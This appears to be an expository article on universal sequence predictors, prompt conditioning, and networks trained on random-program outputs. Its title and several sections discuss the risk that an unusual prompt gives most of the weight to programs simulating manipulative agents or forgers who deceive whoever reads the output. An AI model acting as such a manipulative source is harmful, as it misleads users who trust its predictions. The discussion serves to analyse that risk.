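# Conditioning universal sequence predictors and the risk of predicting manipulative agents

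## Universal prediction and what it means to condition it

A universal sequence predictor is a mathematical ideal of learning from data. It reads a string one symbol at a time and assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next. Ordinary predictors use a limited family of hypotheses suited to the problem, whereas the universal predictor uses every computer program that could have printed the string, with more weight on shorter programs. Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964, and Levin improved the mathematics a few years later. It has since become a standard way to make Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, precise.

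Conditioning a predictor means fixing some observations, usually as a prompt, and reading off what it predicts will follow. This makes the predictor useful for more than forecasting. For example, someone who wants a proof could write the title and abstract of a paper that contains it and take the predicted continuation. But a text can have more than one possible author, and the most likely source of an unusual prompt might be an AI system, or an agent inside a simulated world who wants to influence whoever reads the output. The size of this risk depends on how the predictor weights its hypotheses and how the prompt changes those weights.

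### Programs and their weights

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory. The theory fixes one such machine, called the reference machine $U$, which reads its program bit by bit from one tape and writes symbols on another, and can never erase what it has written. Choosing $U$ amounts to choosing a programming language, which the theory needs because the length of a program makes sense only in some language.

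Now replace the program with fair coin flips. The chance that the flips spell out a particular program $p$ of length $\ell(p)$ bits is $2^{-\ell(p)}$. The chance that the machine's output begins with the string $x$ is the universal prior of $x$, also known as the Solomonoff prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, who train neural networks to approximate it, define it as

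$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $x*$ stands for any output that starts with $x$. A program enters the sum only if the machine has read all of it, so nobody can inflate the total by adding bits that the machine never looks at.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program has weight $1/1{,}024$ and an 11-bit program has weight $1/2{,}048$. A string gets a high prior if a short program prints it, or if a great many longer ones do. Running time does not affect the weight, so a program that computes for a billion years before printing its first symbol has the same weight as a program of equal length that prints immediately.

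Forecasts come from the prior by division. If the string so far is $x$, the probability that the next symbol is $a$ is

$$M(a \mid x) = \frac{M(xa)}{M(x)}$$

Some programs print $x$ and then run forever without printing anything more, so the forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. A normalised version of $M$ rescales them to add up to one. Grau-Moya and colleagues prefer this version because a neural network's forecasts always add up to one and the rescaling preserves $M$'s convergence guarantee.

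### Conditioning as elimination

Division hides what is going on among the programs. Bayes' rule makes it visible. A program either prints the prefix or it does not, so the likelihood of the prefix given a program is one or zero, and the posterior probability of a program that prints $x$ is

$$P(p \mid x) = \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{M(x)}$$

while every other program gets zero. Conditioning throws out the programs that contradict the prefix and scales up the rest by a common factor. It does nothing else.

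Suppose exactly three programs print a given prefix, with lengths of 10, 12 and 15 bits. Their weights, in units of $2^{-15}$, are 32, 8 and 1, for a total of 41. If the 10-bit program prints a 0 next and the other two print a 1, the predictor gives 0 a probability of about 78 percent and 1 a probability of about 22 percent. If the next bit is a 1, the predictor discards the 10-bit program.

| Program | Prior weight | Share given the prefix | Share after the further 1 |
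|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 78% | 0 |
| 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 20% | 89% |
| 15 bits | 1/32,768 | 2% | 11% |

The weights of the two surviving programs are still in a ratio of eight to one, but the 15-bit program's share has risen from about 2 percent to 11 percent because the other programs were eliminated. In general, a surviving program's posterior share is its original weight divided by $M(x)$, so the more improbable the prefix, the larger the share of any program that still fits it. A program with negligible initial weight can therefore dominate the prediction if the prompt is unusual enough to eliminate its competitors.

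A second form of the same predictor is more convenient for processes that involve chance. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) treats the hypotheses as probability distributions over sequences. A distribution $\nu$ starts with a weight proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that generates data according to $\nu$. After a prefix $x$, the weight becomes proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$, so hypotheses that predict the data poorly lose weight gradually instead of being eliminated outright. The two definitions of $M$ agree up to a constant factor.

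If a fair coin takes 10 bits to describe and the rule "print zeros forever" takes 15, the coin starts with 32 times the rule's weight. Each observed 0 has probability 1/2 under the coin and 1 under the rule, so it halves that ratio. The two have equal weight after five zeros, and after twenty the rule has 32,768 times the coin's weight.

### Solomonoff's bound

Why would anyone trust forecasts that come from such an indiscriminate pool of hypotheses? The main reason is a theorem that Solomonoff published in 1978. Let $\mu$ be the true source of the data, a computable probability distribution over sequences. Then

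$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim\mu} \sum_{a} \big(M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 \;\le\; K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The left side is the squared gap between the predictor's forecast and the correct probability, averaged over the prefixes $x_{<t}$ that the source might produce and summed over all time steps. The right side is a fixed number, so the sum is finite. Its terms must therefore shrink to zero, which means the forecasts converge to the correct probabilities.

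The bound holds because the source $\mu$ is itself one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. $M(x)$ is therefore at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for strings $x$ of any length, so the logarithm of $\mu(x)/M(x)$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. The average of this logarithm over strings from $\mu$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it splits into one term per symbol. Each term is at least as large as the squared error at that symbol, so the expected total squared error is also at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$.

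For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total is about 693, so the expected squared error can exceed 0.01 at most about 69,300 times in an infinite sequence. The theorem does not determine at which positions this happens. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, point out that the universality of $M$ rules out useful statements about its accuracy at any particular moment.

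If the source is a deterministic program of $N$ bits that prints zeros and ones, a predictor that always bets on the more likely symbol makes at most $N$ errors. Each wrong bet eliminates the programs that did not print the right symbol, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program always keeps its weight of $2^{-N}$, so the remaining weight can halve at most $N$ times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on universal learning, gives a looser limit of about $1.4N$ errors.

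These results depend on assumptions about $\mu$, of which computability is perhaps the mildest. The thesis gives the example of a biased coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. The predictor's probabilities for the whole infinite future never converge to the true ones, but its forecasts of the next flip still become accurate on average over time. The theorem also assumes that $\mu$ is fixed in advance. It would not cover a source that always did the opposite of what $M$ forecast, because $M$ is uncomputable and so is anything that depends on $M$ in this way.

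The remaining assumption sits in the small subscript under the expectation sign. The average runs over prefixes that $\mu$ itself produced.

### When the user writes the prefix

A prompt usually breaks that last assumption. The user makes up a text, perhaps one that no part of the world would have generated, and asks for its continuation. Solomonoff's bound does not cover the result.

Suppose the true source is the fair coin. It produces twenty zeros in a row about once in a million attempts, so even a gross error after such a run adds almost nothing to the average error. But a user can type twenty zeros at any time. The coin would still produce a 1 next half of the time, while a predictor whose hypotheses were the coin and the rule would assign a 1 a probability of about one in 65,000.

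More generally, the bound guarantees only that the error after a specific prefix $x$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2 / \mu(x)$. For a prompt that the source would write with probability $2^{-100}$, this limit is far above 2, the maximum squared error on a single symbol, so it doesn't constrain the next prediction. Chernov and colleagues note informally that $M$ can predict very badly when the past is not typical of the source. They also prove that the coin example generalizes. For every computable source that gives each finite string positive probability, there is a computable sequence along which $M$ disagrees with the source, and for most positions the disagreement is at least about the logarithm of the position.

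Their paper contains a weaker guarantee that does hold for every prefix. For any prefix $x$ and any continuation $y$,

$$\log_2 \frac{\mu(y \mid x)}{M(y \mid x)} \;\le\; K(\mu \mid x) + K(\ell(x)) + \text{constant}$$

Here $K(\mu \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ when the program can use $x$ as input, and $K(\ell(x))$ is the complexity of the prefix's length. The second term grows slowly with that length and is at most about 20 bits for a prefix of a thousand symbols, again up to a constant. So the total future error is finite even after a bizarre prompt, provided that the real source supplies all the symbols after it.

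A prompt does not satisfy that proviso. The predictor recovers because genuine symbols from $\mu$ rule out the wrong programs. When the predictor writes the continuation, it adds only its own symbols to the prefix, and these carry no information about $\mu$. On average, they leave the programs' shares unchanged. If a wrong program has the largest share at the end of the prompt, nothing in the procedure corrects this before the user reads the answer.

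"Another zero" is a sensible answer if the question is what tends to come after twenty zeros, but wrong if the question is what this coin would do next. It is sensible in the first case because most of the weight belongs to a rule that prints zeros. Users can only use a prompt to ask about the text, though they often want to know about its source.

### Observation conditionals

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine the same gap for large language models, which they propose to treat as predictors of the world. Their central concept is the "camera", the process that turns the world into the predictor's data. For a language model, this process includes people writing about events online, the scraping and filtering of web pages, and the conversion of the resulting text into the symbols in the training set. To predict those symbols well, a model needs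 some representation of both the world and the camera.

When conditioned on an observation, the model infers which hidden states of the world were likely to have produced it, and uses them to predict further observations. The inference can run backwards in time. In one of the paper's examples, news that somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was already in the ground yesterday. The model may also infer something the user did not foresee. If a prompt states that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him may infer that he went home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area may infer an earthquake. When the ordinary explanation is ruled out, probability shifts to a rarer one, as it did to the 15-bit program in the toy case.

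A prompt imposes what Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional, which is a condition on what appears through the camera rather than on what is true. In their example, taken from earlier work, a predictor watches a vault. The user would like to condition on the diamond being in the vault, but can condition only on the camera showing a diamond, and a thief may have put a screen with a picture of one in front of the lens. Adding more labels to the data helps only up to a point. A web address that marks an article as the *New York Times*'s own is better evidence than the newspaper's name at the top of a prompt, but the address is still an observation that somebody can fake.

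Programs enter the sum $M(x)$ according to what they print, so a user can condition the universal prior on the text of a report but not on the report being true. Suppose a 40-bit program simulates a world in which a newspaper truthfully reports a discovery, and a 43-bit program simulates one in which a forger writes the identical report. The first program has eight times the weight of the second before the prompt, and the ratio stays the same afterwards because both print the report. A longer prompt can shift the ratio only if it contains something that one program prints and the other does not, and a forger who anticipates such checks will leave very few such differences.

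Even with this restriction, many facts leave traces that would be hard to counterfeit, and a careful user can condition on those traces. How well this works depends on how much weight the prior gives to counterfeiters, which in turn depends on the reference machine.

### Two old difficulties and a dilemma

Critics of universal prediction have long pointed out that $M$ depends on the choice of $U$. On another machine, the three programs in the toy case might take 15, 12 and 10 bits instead of 10, 12 and 15, which would change their shares from 78, 20 and 2 percent to 2, 20 and 78 percent.

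*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic modulo 19, in which an unknown function is observed to map 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fit these observations, but at 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first looks simpler only in a language in which it is shorter to write. Any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some code. Even a universal prior can match any distribution over sequences of a given finite length, with a suitable choice of machine.

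The usual reply appeals to convergence. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translation program. If the translator takes $c$ bits, the prior of one machine is never smaller than $2^{-c}$ times the prior of the other, and switching machines adds at most $c \ln 2$ to the error bound. With enough data, the predictions of the two machines almost surely converge. Ebtekar and colleagues rely instead on the choice of machine. They propose measuring program length relative to an "information vantage point", a machine with access to everything the predictor's user already knows. Another method can then outpredict theirs only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. Predictions still depend on the machine, but the proposal gives a reason for choosing a particular one.

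The other old difficulty is that no algorithm computes $M$. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, states that $M$ is enumerable but not estimable. Running more programs for longer gives values that approach $M(x)$ from below, but we can never know how close they are, because a program that has printed nothing for a million steps may still print $x$. The forecast $M(a \mid x)$ is a ratio of two such numbers, so an estimate of it can err in either direction. The usual reply is that approximations are good enough. A computer can stop after a fixed number of steps and ignore programs above a fixed length, and $M$ remains the ideal to aim for.

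Neth, a critic whom Ebtekar and colleagues cite, argues that these two replies undermine each other. The argument uses a diagonal construction that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Take any computable probability distribution $p$ over infinite sequences of bits. Build a sequence one bit at a time, writing a 1 if $p$ assigns 1 a probability below one half, and a 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because $p$ is. Yet $p$ never assigns the next bit a probability above one half, so it assigns the whole sequence probability zero. If $p$ is a fair coin, the sequence is all zeros, and $p$ assigns each new zero a probability of one half no matter how many zeros came before.

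Every computable approximation to $M$ has a blind spot of this kind, and different approximations can have different ones. When one distribution assigns zero probability to something to which another assigns positive probability, the theorem that guaranteed convergence no longer applies. The two may keep disagreeing however much data they share, and may even approach complete disagreement. A defender of universal prediction must therefore either accept a predictor that nobody can run or use an approximation and lose the guarantee that the choice of machine stops mattering with enough data.

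Neth does not show that any two particular approximations will disagree, and a defender could require all acceptable approximations to share the same blind spots. But that would rule out some computable patterns before any data came in, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. Even before Neth's argument, the convergence reply offered little reassurance to someone conditioning a predictor, because prompts are short. If a prompt carries fewer bits of evidence than it takes to write a translator between two machines, the choice of machine can determine which programs dominate the answer. Any predictor that people can build is also computable, so it falls on the computable side of the dilemma.

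The reference machine also affects how much weight $M$ gives to programs that simulate worlds containing beings who can plan. The sum includes every program, and some short ones simulate a whole world for long enough that such beings arise. If such a program's output depends on what those beings decide, their decisions enter the forecasts of $M$ with the same weight, $2^{-\ell(p)}$, as the output of any other program of that length.

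## Neural networks trained on the output of random programs

$M$ is incomputable, but sampling from it is easy in principle: one feeds fair coin flips to the reference machine as its program and records what it prints. Grau-Moya and colleagues generate millions of such outputs, with limits on the machine, and train neural networks to predict them. If training goes well, the networks' predictions should approach those of the universal predictor.

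### Sampling, running and predicting

Training repeats a short loop. A random number generator writes a program, and a computer runs it and records the output. The network reads this output from left to right and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the log loss

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

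where $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the network gave to the symbol that actually came next. A confident forecast costs almost nothing if it is right and a great deal if it is wrong.

Because each sequence comes from a newly sampled program, memorising old outputs helps very little. The network has to learn to infer from the symbols so far what kind of program is running, which is a form of meta-learning. The weights stay fixed after training, so any further adaptation happens as the network processes the prompt.

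The network's preference for short programs comes only from how often their outputs appear in the training data, which doesn't include the programs or their lengths. When coin flips determine each program's bits, a particular 10-bit program comes up 32 times as often as a particular 15-bit one, so its output also appears 32 times as often.

### Why log loss leads to a Bayesian mixture

The three programs of 10, 12 and 15 bits in the earlier example print the same prefix. Out of every 41 training sequences that start with this prefix, about 32 come from the 10-bit program and continue with a 0, while the other nine continue with a 1. A network that gives 0 a probability of 32/41, or 78 percent, has an average log loss of 0.76 bits on the next symbol. The average would be 1 bit with a forecast of 50 percent and 1.01 bits with an overconfident forecast of 95 percent. Average log loss is lowest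 when the forecast equals the true frequency, which here is the Bayesian posterior.

The same holds for whole sequences. Let $\xi$ be the mixture of all the sources that the generator can sample, each weighted by its sampling probability. Li and Teng split the average log loss of any predictor $\rho$ on sequences of length $n$ into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_n(\rho) = H(\xi_{1:n}) + D^{\,n}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \rho)$$

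The first part is the entropy of the mixture, which no predictor can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mixture and the predictor. It is zero only if $\rho$ gives every string of length $n$ the same probability as $\xi$, so the mixture is the unique minimiser. A network that reached the minimum would weight programs by their posterior probabilities without being programmed to.

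To match the exact mixture's forecasts, a network must be able to represent the mixture, and training must find the right weights, according to Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of this line of research. They call the remaining difference between the mixture's forecast and the network's the amortization gap. It can come from a network that is too small, too little data or imperfect optimisation.

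The loss also weights each prefix by how often the generator produces it, so a prefix that appears in one training sequence out of a billion, or in none, has almost no effect on the average loss. Low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a network forecasts well after an improbable prompt, and Li and Teng's error bounds for imperfectly trained predictors are much worse for sources with little prior weight.

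### A universal prior with limits

As described so far, the loop could get stuck on its first program. Some programs run forever without printing anything, others never stop printing, and there are infinitely many programs to choose from. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore impose three limits: a maximum program length $L$, a maximum number of computation steps $s$ and a maximum output length $n$. The result is a computable version of the universal prior,

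$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{\substack{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L \\ U^s(p)=x*}} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

for strings of up to $n$ symbols, and zero for longer ones. Here $U^s$ is the reference machine stopped after $s$ steps.

Running time has no effect on a program's weight in $M$, but a program that needs more than $s$ steps to print $x$ contributes nothing to $M_{s,L,n}(x)$, however short it is. Raising a limit can only add programs to the sum, so the bounded prior rises towards $M$ as the limits grow. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that training a network on samples drawn under ever higher limits would lead it to the normalised version of $M$, up to the length of the training sequences. The proof assumes that the network can represent the target and that the training algorithm finds it, assumptions they call unrealistic.

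Bloem (2025) points out in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* that sampling from a universal machine is time-bounded in practice even without an explicit step limit, because anyone waiting for the machine to print something will wait only a finite time.

### The BrainPhoque experiment

Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote BrainPhoque, a variant of the minimal programming language Brainf\*ck, as their reference machine. Its memory is a row of cells that each hold a number from 0 to 16. The seven instructions move a pointer left or right, raise or lower the number under it, open or close a loop, and print the number. The program `+[.]`, for example, raises the first cell to 1 and then prints 1 over and over. If all seven instructions are equally likely, one random program in 2,401 starts with these four instructions.

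The machine draws each instruction at random when it first needs it, so it writes and runs the program at the same time. It skips unmatched closing brackets, which makes every program valid. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps, use up to 200 memory cells and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17.

The experiment compared five architectures: plain RNNs, LSTMs, RNNs with an external stack, RNNs with an external tape, and Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. RNNs, or recurrent networks, read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. LSTMs are recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory. Each architecture came in three sizes, with three random initialisations per size. The largest Transformer had six layers and an internal width of 256. Training ran for 500,000 iterations of 128 sequences each, or 64 million sequences in total.

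The clearest test instead used data from variable-order Markov sources, where the probability of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of them matter varies with the context. An algorithm called Context Tree Weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture over these sources, so the researchers knew what a perfect network would predict. The largest Transformer and the largest LSTM matched the algorithm on sequences of 256 bits. On individual sequences, the Transformer's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

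The networks also learned a mixture of 15 tasks from the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. The tasks included reversing a string, sorting and binary addition. The largest Transformer did best on these tasks by a clear margin.

Results on the random-program data are harder to interpret because the ideal predictions can't be computed. Larger networks predicted better, and longer programs were harder to predict. As a benchmark, the researchers calculated an upper limit on the ideal predictor's loss from the length of the program behind each sequence, after removing instructions that had no effect. Every network's loss was below this limit, which is notable because the calculation used the hidden programs and the networks were given only the outputs. But the researchers describe the limit as loose, so beating it doesn't show how close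 any network came to the ideal.

The networks transferred modestly to other data. Transformers trained only on BrainPhoque outputs became slightly more accurate on the Chomsky tasks, while LSTMs transferred best to the Markov sources. The training data probably limited the networks' performance, since only about one random program in 5,000 printed anything other than a regular pattern. At that rate, the 64 million training sequences contained about 13,000 irregular ones.

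Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the networks on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. Transformer forecasts deteriorated rapidly after symbol 256 in all three kinds of data, often to an error ten times that of the other architectures. LSTM forecasts deteriorated least. Context Tree Weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer at any length, and a Transformer that had matched it at 256 symbols no longer did at 1,024. Genewein and colleagues think the likely cause is the signal that marks each symbol's position in a Transformer, since positions after 256 never occurred in training. A long prompt can therefore make the mixture a poor description of a network's behaviour, even if every symbol comes from a familiar source.

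### How Bayesian are trained networks?

Other experiments where the exact solution is known support the mixture account. Genewein and colleagues review work by Mikulik and colleagues in which LSTMs trained on flips of biased coins made the same predictions as an exact Bayesian predictor, and their internal states corresponded to the Bayesian predictor's counts of heads and tails. In another test, where the source's bias changed without warning, transformers and LSTMs closely matched the exact solution and quickly revised their predictions after each change.

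The evidence from large language models is less favourable. An exact Bayesian predictor's beliefs should not drift on average as it generates its own continuation, a condition called the martingale property. Falck and co-workers tested language models for this property on data whose order should not matter, and found systematic violations. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the minimum of the loss, which real models do not reach. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it makes the theorem less useful for predicting what a particular model will do.

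*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises the related objection that a model can predict well, and may even implement algorithms internally, without weighting programs by $2^{-\ell(p)}$. Good compression therefore does not establish that a model approximates $M$. For networks trained on the output of random programs, the sampling procedure at least determines the target. For a language model trained on human text, the comparison with $M$ rests on a looser argument, which Genewein and colleagues endorse, that sufficiently diverse text acts like a heavily biased sample of all computable sources.

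### Changing the program distribution

If only one program in 5,000 produces an irregular output, uniform sampling wastes most of the training budget. An obvious remedy is to sample promising programs more often, but this changes the prior, and the new prior might no longer be universal. Theorem 9 of *Learning Universal Predictors* shows that it usually will be. Replace the coin-flip weight of each program $q$ with a probability $Q(q)$:

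$$M_U^Q(x) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q)=x*} Q(q)$$

This prior is universal if $Q$ is a computable probability measure that gives every finite string of program symbols a positive probability, and if, for any infinite program, the probability of its first $n$ symbols goes to zero as $n$ grows.

The proof uses arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, to turn fair coin flips into programs distributed according to $Q$, and to turn such programs back into fair flips. Feeding the converter's output into the machine $U$ gives a new machine $V$, whose ordinary universal prior is exactly $M_U^Q$. The third condition guarantees that the supply of randomness never runs out. Choosing a program distribution is thus equivalent to choosing a reference machine, and the new prior keeps Solomonoff's guarantee, with program lengths measured on $V$.

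$Q$ must be a probability measure. Weights of $4^{-\ell(q)}$ also favour short programs and give every program positive weight, but the weights of a program's two one-bit extensions sum to only half the program's own weight. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a predictor with these weights fails on a fair coin because, with probability one, it gives the next flip a probability below one third infinitely often.

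To find a better $Q$, they sampled programs uniformly, discarded those with boring outputs, and fitted a simple statistical model to the rest. The model chooses each instruction based on the previous two. It learned to print more often, raising the average probability of the print instruction from 0.14 to 0.27, and almost never to follow a step left with a step right. The share of interesting programs rose from 0.02 to 2.5 percent, which they report as a 137-fold improvement. They had not yet retrained their networks on the new data at the time of the report, so the reported gain is in the share of interesting programs, not in prediction.

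Universality is also a weak constraint on $Q$. The theorem ensures that no program is ruled out, but changing $Q$, like changing the machine, can still change which programs dominate after a short prompt. Any safeguard that works through the program distribution would have to use this freedom in choosing $Q$.

### Random computation as pretraining

Researchers have since tried random computation as training data for more practical tasks. Bloem generates the data with randomly initialised LSTMs instead of random programs. Each LSTM transforms a sequence, often one that an earlier LSTM produced, and a Transformer learns to predict the results. Repeating the transformation adds structure, and Bloem proves that enough repetitions can cover whatever a universal machine prints within a given number of steps. But the guarantee weakens exponentially with the number of steps, so it is weak evidence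 about how much weight long computations receive in practice.

Without any training on real data, Bloem's Transformer predicted all six test datasets better than chance. On some, it beat a simple Markov model that learned from the same context. Performance improved with scale. When later fine-tuned on real data, including natural language and code, the Transformer converged faster and generalised better than one without this pretraining.

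In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) return to random programs but let a second network choose them. This generator writes programs in a language similar to Brainf\*ck, and a learner predicts their outputs. A program earns a high reward if training on its output would change the learner's weights along the direction in which they have moved over the second half of training so far. This is meant to favour material that builds on what the learner has already learned. Rewarding the generator for outputs that are hard to predict would favour random noise.

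For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues trained other networks on programs in the same language drawn from a fixed universal prior, which favours short programs. These networks improved much more slowly with additional computing power. They also showed little ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt, whereas the self-play learner reached almost 100 percent accuracy on reversing strings after enough examples. The researchers searched 164 million programs sampled from the fixed prior for five families of mathematical sequence and found only arithmetic ones, such as 1, 3, 5, 7. The self-play generator produced all five, including the Fibonacci numbers, within 512 rounds.

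The researchers trained only models with fewer than 25 million parameters, and they used some real text and DNA to choose training settings, though never to update the weights. Still, the comparison suggests that sampling is a serious bottleneck in training a universal predictor. A uniform sampler reaches complicated programs so rarely that even a modest search procedure does far better. The search complicates the theory, however, because the generator's distribution over programs keeps changing. The learner's target is therefore a mixture that shifts with the history of training instead of one fixed prior.

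Work on language models has mostly used artificial data to prepare models for training on text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses abstract data as a warm-up. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) cites a result in which data from formal languages helped a billion-parameter language model more per symbol than natural language did. Formal languages are much narrower than the set of all programs, so the result does not show that data from random programs would help as much.

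Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest mixing random-program outputs into existing datasets, but they do not test this. Li and Teng offer a theoretical reason why it might help. A source that rarely appears in real data has little weight in the mixture, and adding synthetic examples raises that weight, which limits the damage from imperfect training.

The minimiser argument also tells us what a mixed network would aim for. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the training sequences comes from random programs and the rest from real text, the target is

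$$P(x) = (1-\lambda)\,R(x) + \lambda\,M_{s,L,n}(x)$$

where $R$ is the distribution of the real text, and the bounded prior is normalised. With $\lambda$ at 1 percent, real text starts with odds of 99 to 1. A prompt that is 1,000 times more probable under random programs than under real text reverses this, to odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of random programs. On ordinary English prose, the random-program part would have almost no influence, but it could take over after a strange enough prompt. The formula applies only if both kinds of data are mixed throughout training. If the network sees random programs first and text afterwards, the final loss contains only text, and the earlier phase can affect the forecasts only through what remains of it in the weights.

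### Three predictors, and where an agent could fit

Claims about the dangers of a "universal" predictor can refer to any of three systems:

| Predictor | What has weight | What limits it | Source of facts about our world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | Every program, by length | Nothing | The observations it conditions on |
| Network trained only on random programs | Programs the generator can sample | Steps, memory, training budget, network size | The prompt alone |
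| Network trained on a mixture | Sampled programs and the sources of real text | The same limits | Real text and the prompt |

Someone who types the title and abstract of a paper into a network trained only on the output of random programs should not expect a proof, because the training data contained no English. Cowsik and colleagues make the same point about facts in general, which a network has to get from contact with the world, however much computation it trains on. The ideal predictor also starts without such facts, but it can extract them from a long enough record of observations. A mixed network would have many of them in its weights before the user typed anything.

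The networks in the BrainPhoque experiment pose no risk from agents inside programs, because programs this small and short-lived cannot contain a planning agent. Two hundred cells, each with 17 possible values, hold about 100 bytes of information. An agent comparing ten options at each of three successive moves would have 1,000 outcomes to consider, and the step limit would allow only one instruction per outcome. That would leave no steps for modeling the world or the person reading the output. The concern about manipulative programs therefore applies to the ideal predictor and to networks trained on a vastly larger scale. A mixed network differs because people and AI systems write the real text in its training data, so its sources would include agents from the start.

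Raising the step limit would not be enough to change this. A sampler that chooses uniformly among seven instructions produces a particular sequence of nine about once in 40 million attempts, so the whole BrainPhoque training run would contain it once or twice. A particular sequence of 100 would appear about once in $10^{84}$ attempts. Many different programs might implement much the same agent, which would improve the odds, but ordinary sampling would still almost never find one unless such programs were extraordinarily common. A learned generator could find one sooner if its training led it to favour programs of this kind, as the self-play results suggest on a far smaller scale.

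The network would also need to predict what such a program does. Grau-Moya and colleagues observe that a straightforward imitation of $M_{s,L,n}$ would need about as many layers as the programs have steps, and enough width to follow many programs in parallel. Networks can sometimes find shortcuts. Genewein and colleagues describe a Transformer with 270 million parameters that Ruoss and co-workers trained on a chess engine's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. It played strong chess without explicit search, at a rating of about 2,300, although it did not fully match the engine. A network can thus approximate a planner's results without running the planner, but this one was trained on a planner's evaluations of hundreds of millions of positions.

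## How far a trained network can be trusted after an improbable prompt

A trained network only approximates the mixture that would minimise its training loss, and the approximation can be much better after some prompts than after others. In an October 2026 preprint, Li and Teng show that a network whose overall training loss is close to the minimum must have almost no error on average over the training distribution, but can still have a large error on a single rare source. A deliberately unusual prompt is more like a rare source than an average one.

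### A small gap and a large error

The theorems compare a trained predictor $\rho$ with the exact mixture $\xi$. The training gap $\eta$ is how many more bits of log loss $\rho$ has than $\xi$ over a whole sequence, averaged over the sequences that $\xi$ generates. The prior weight $w$ of a source $\mu$ is the probability that the generator picks $\mu$ for a training sequence.

Li and Teng use the same total squared error as Solomonoff, and prove that for a source of weight $w$ it is at most

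$$S(\mu,\rho) \;\le\; \frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The factor in front is about 1.1. The logarithm also appears in Solomonoff's bound for the ideal predictor, while the term $\eta/w$ comes from imperfect training.

Suppose a source has weight $2^{-20}$, so it supplies about one training sequence in a million, and the network's gap is 0.001 bit. The ideal term is 20, and the approximation term is $0.001 \times 2^{20}$, or about 1,049. A fifty-fifty guess about a bit that the source has already determined adds 1/2 to the error, so 1,049 corresponds to roughly 2,100 blind guesses. The approximation term is so large because sequences from this source make up only a fraction $w$ of the average, so an extra loss of $\eta/w$ bits on them raises the average loss by just $\eta$.

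Outside researchers have had little time to scrutinize the preprint. Li and Teng say that they used AI tools for "developing and drafting all proofs" and that they checked and revised the results. The central argument for their lower bound is short enough to check by hand.

### The rare-prefix construction

To show that the term $\eta/w$ is unavoidable, Li and Teng build a predictor with a tiny training gap and a huge error. Their source always prints the same infinite sequence of bits, and $y$ is one of its opening stretches. A training sequence starts with $y$ with probability $q$. The new predictor matches the exact mixture everywhere except after $y$, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next $N$ bits of the source's sequence.

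A fifty-fifty guess adds at most one bit of log loss compared with the best forecast, and each of these guesses occurs in training with probability at most $q$. Together, the $N$ guesses add at most $qN$ bits to the training gap. But when the source itself supplies the data, the predictor makes all $N$ guesses, and each adds 1/2 to the error. With $q = 2^{-20}$ and a permitted gap of 0.001 bit, the predictor can guess 1,048 times in a row. Its error on this source is then at least 524, even though its average log loss in training is within 0.001 bit of the optimum.

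The probability $q$ can't be smaller than $w$, because the source contributes $w$ to it. To match the upper bound, Li and Teng therefore need openings that few other sources would print. They use strings of $m$ ones, a zero and $m$ further bits, chosen so that no program shorter than $m$ bits prints the string. The source prints this string and then zeros forever. After the opening, its posterior share is $w/q$, which stays above a fixed fraction however large $m$ is. The altered predictor thus starts guessing just when the exact mixture gives the true source substantial weight. The construction works for infinitely many sources.

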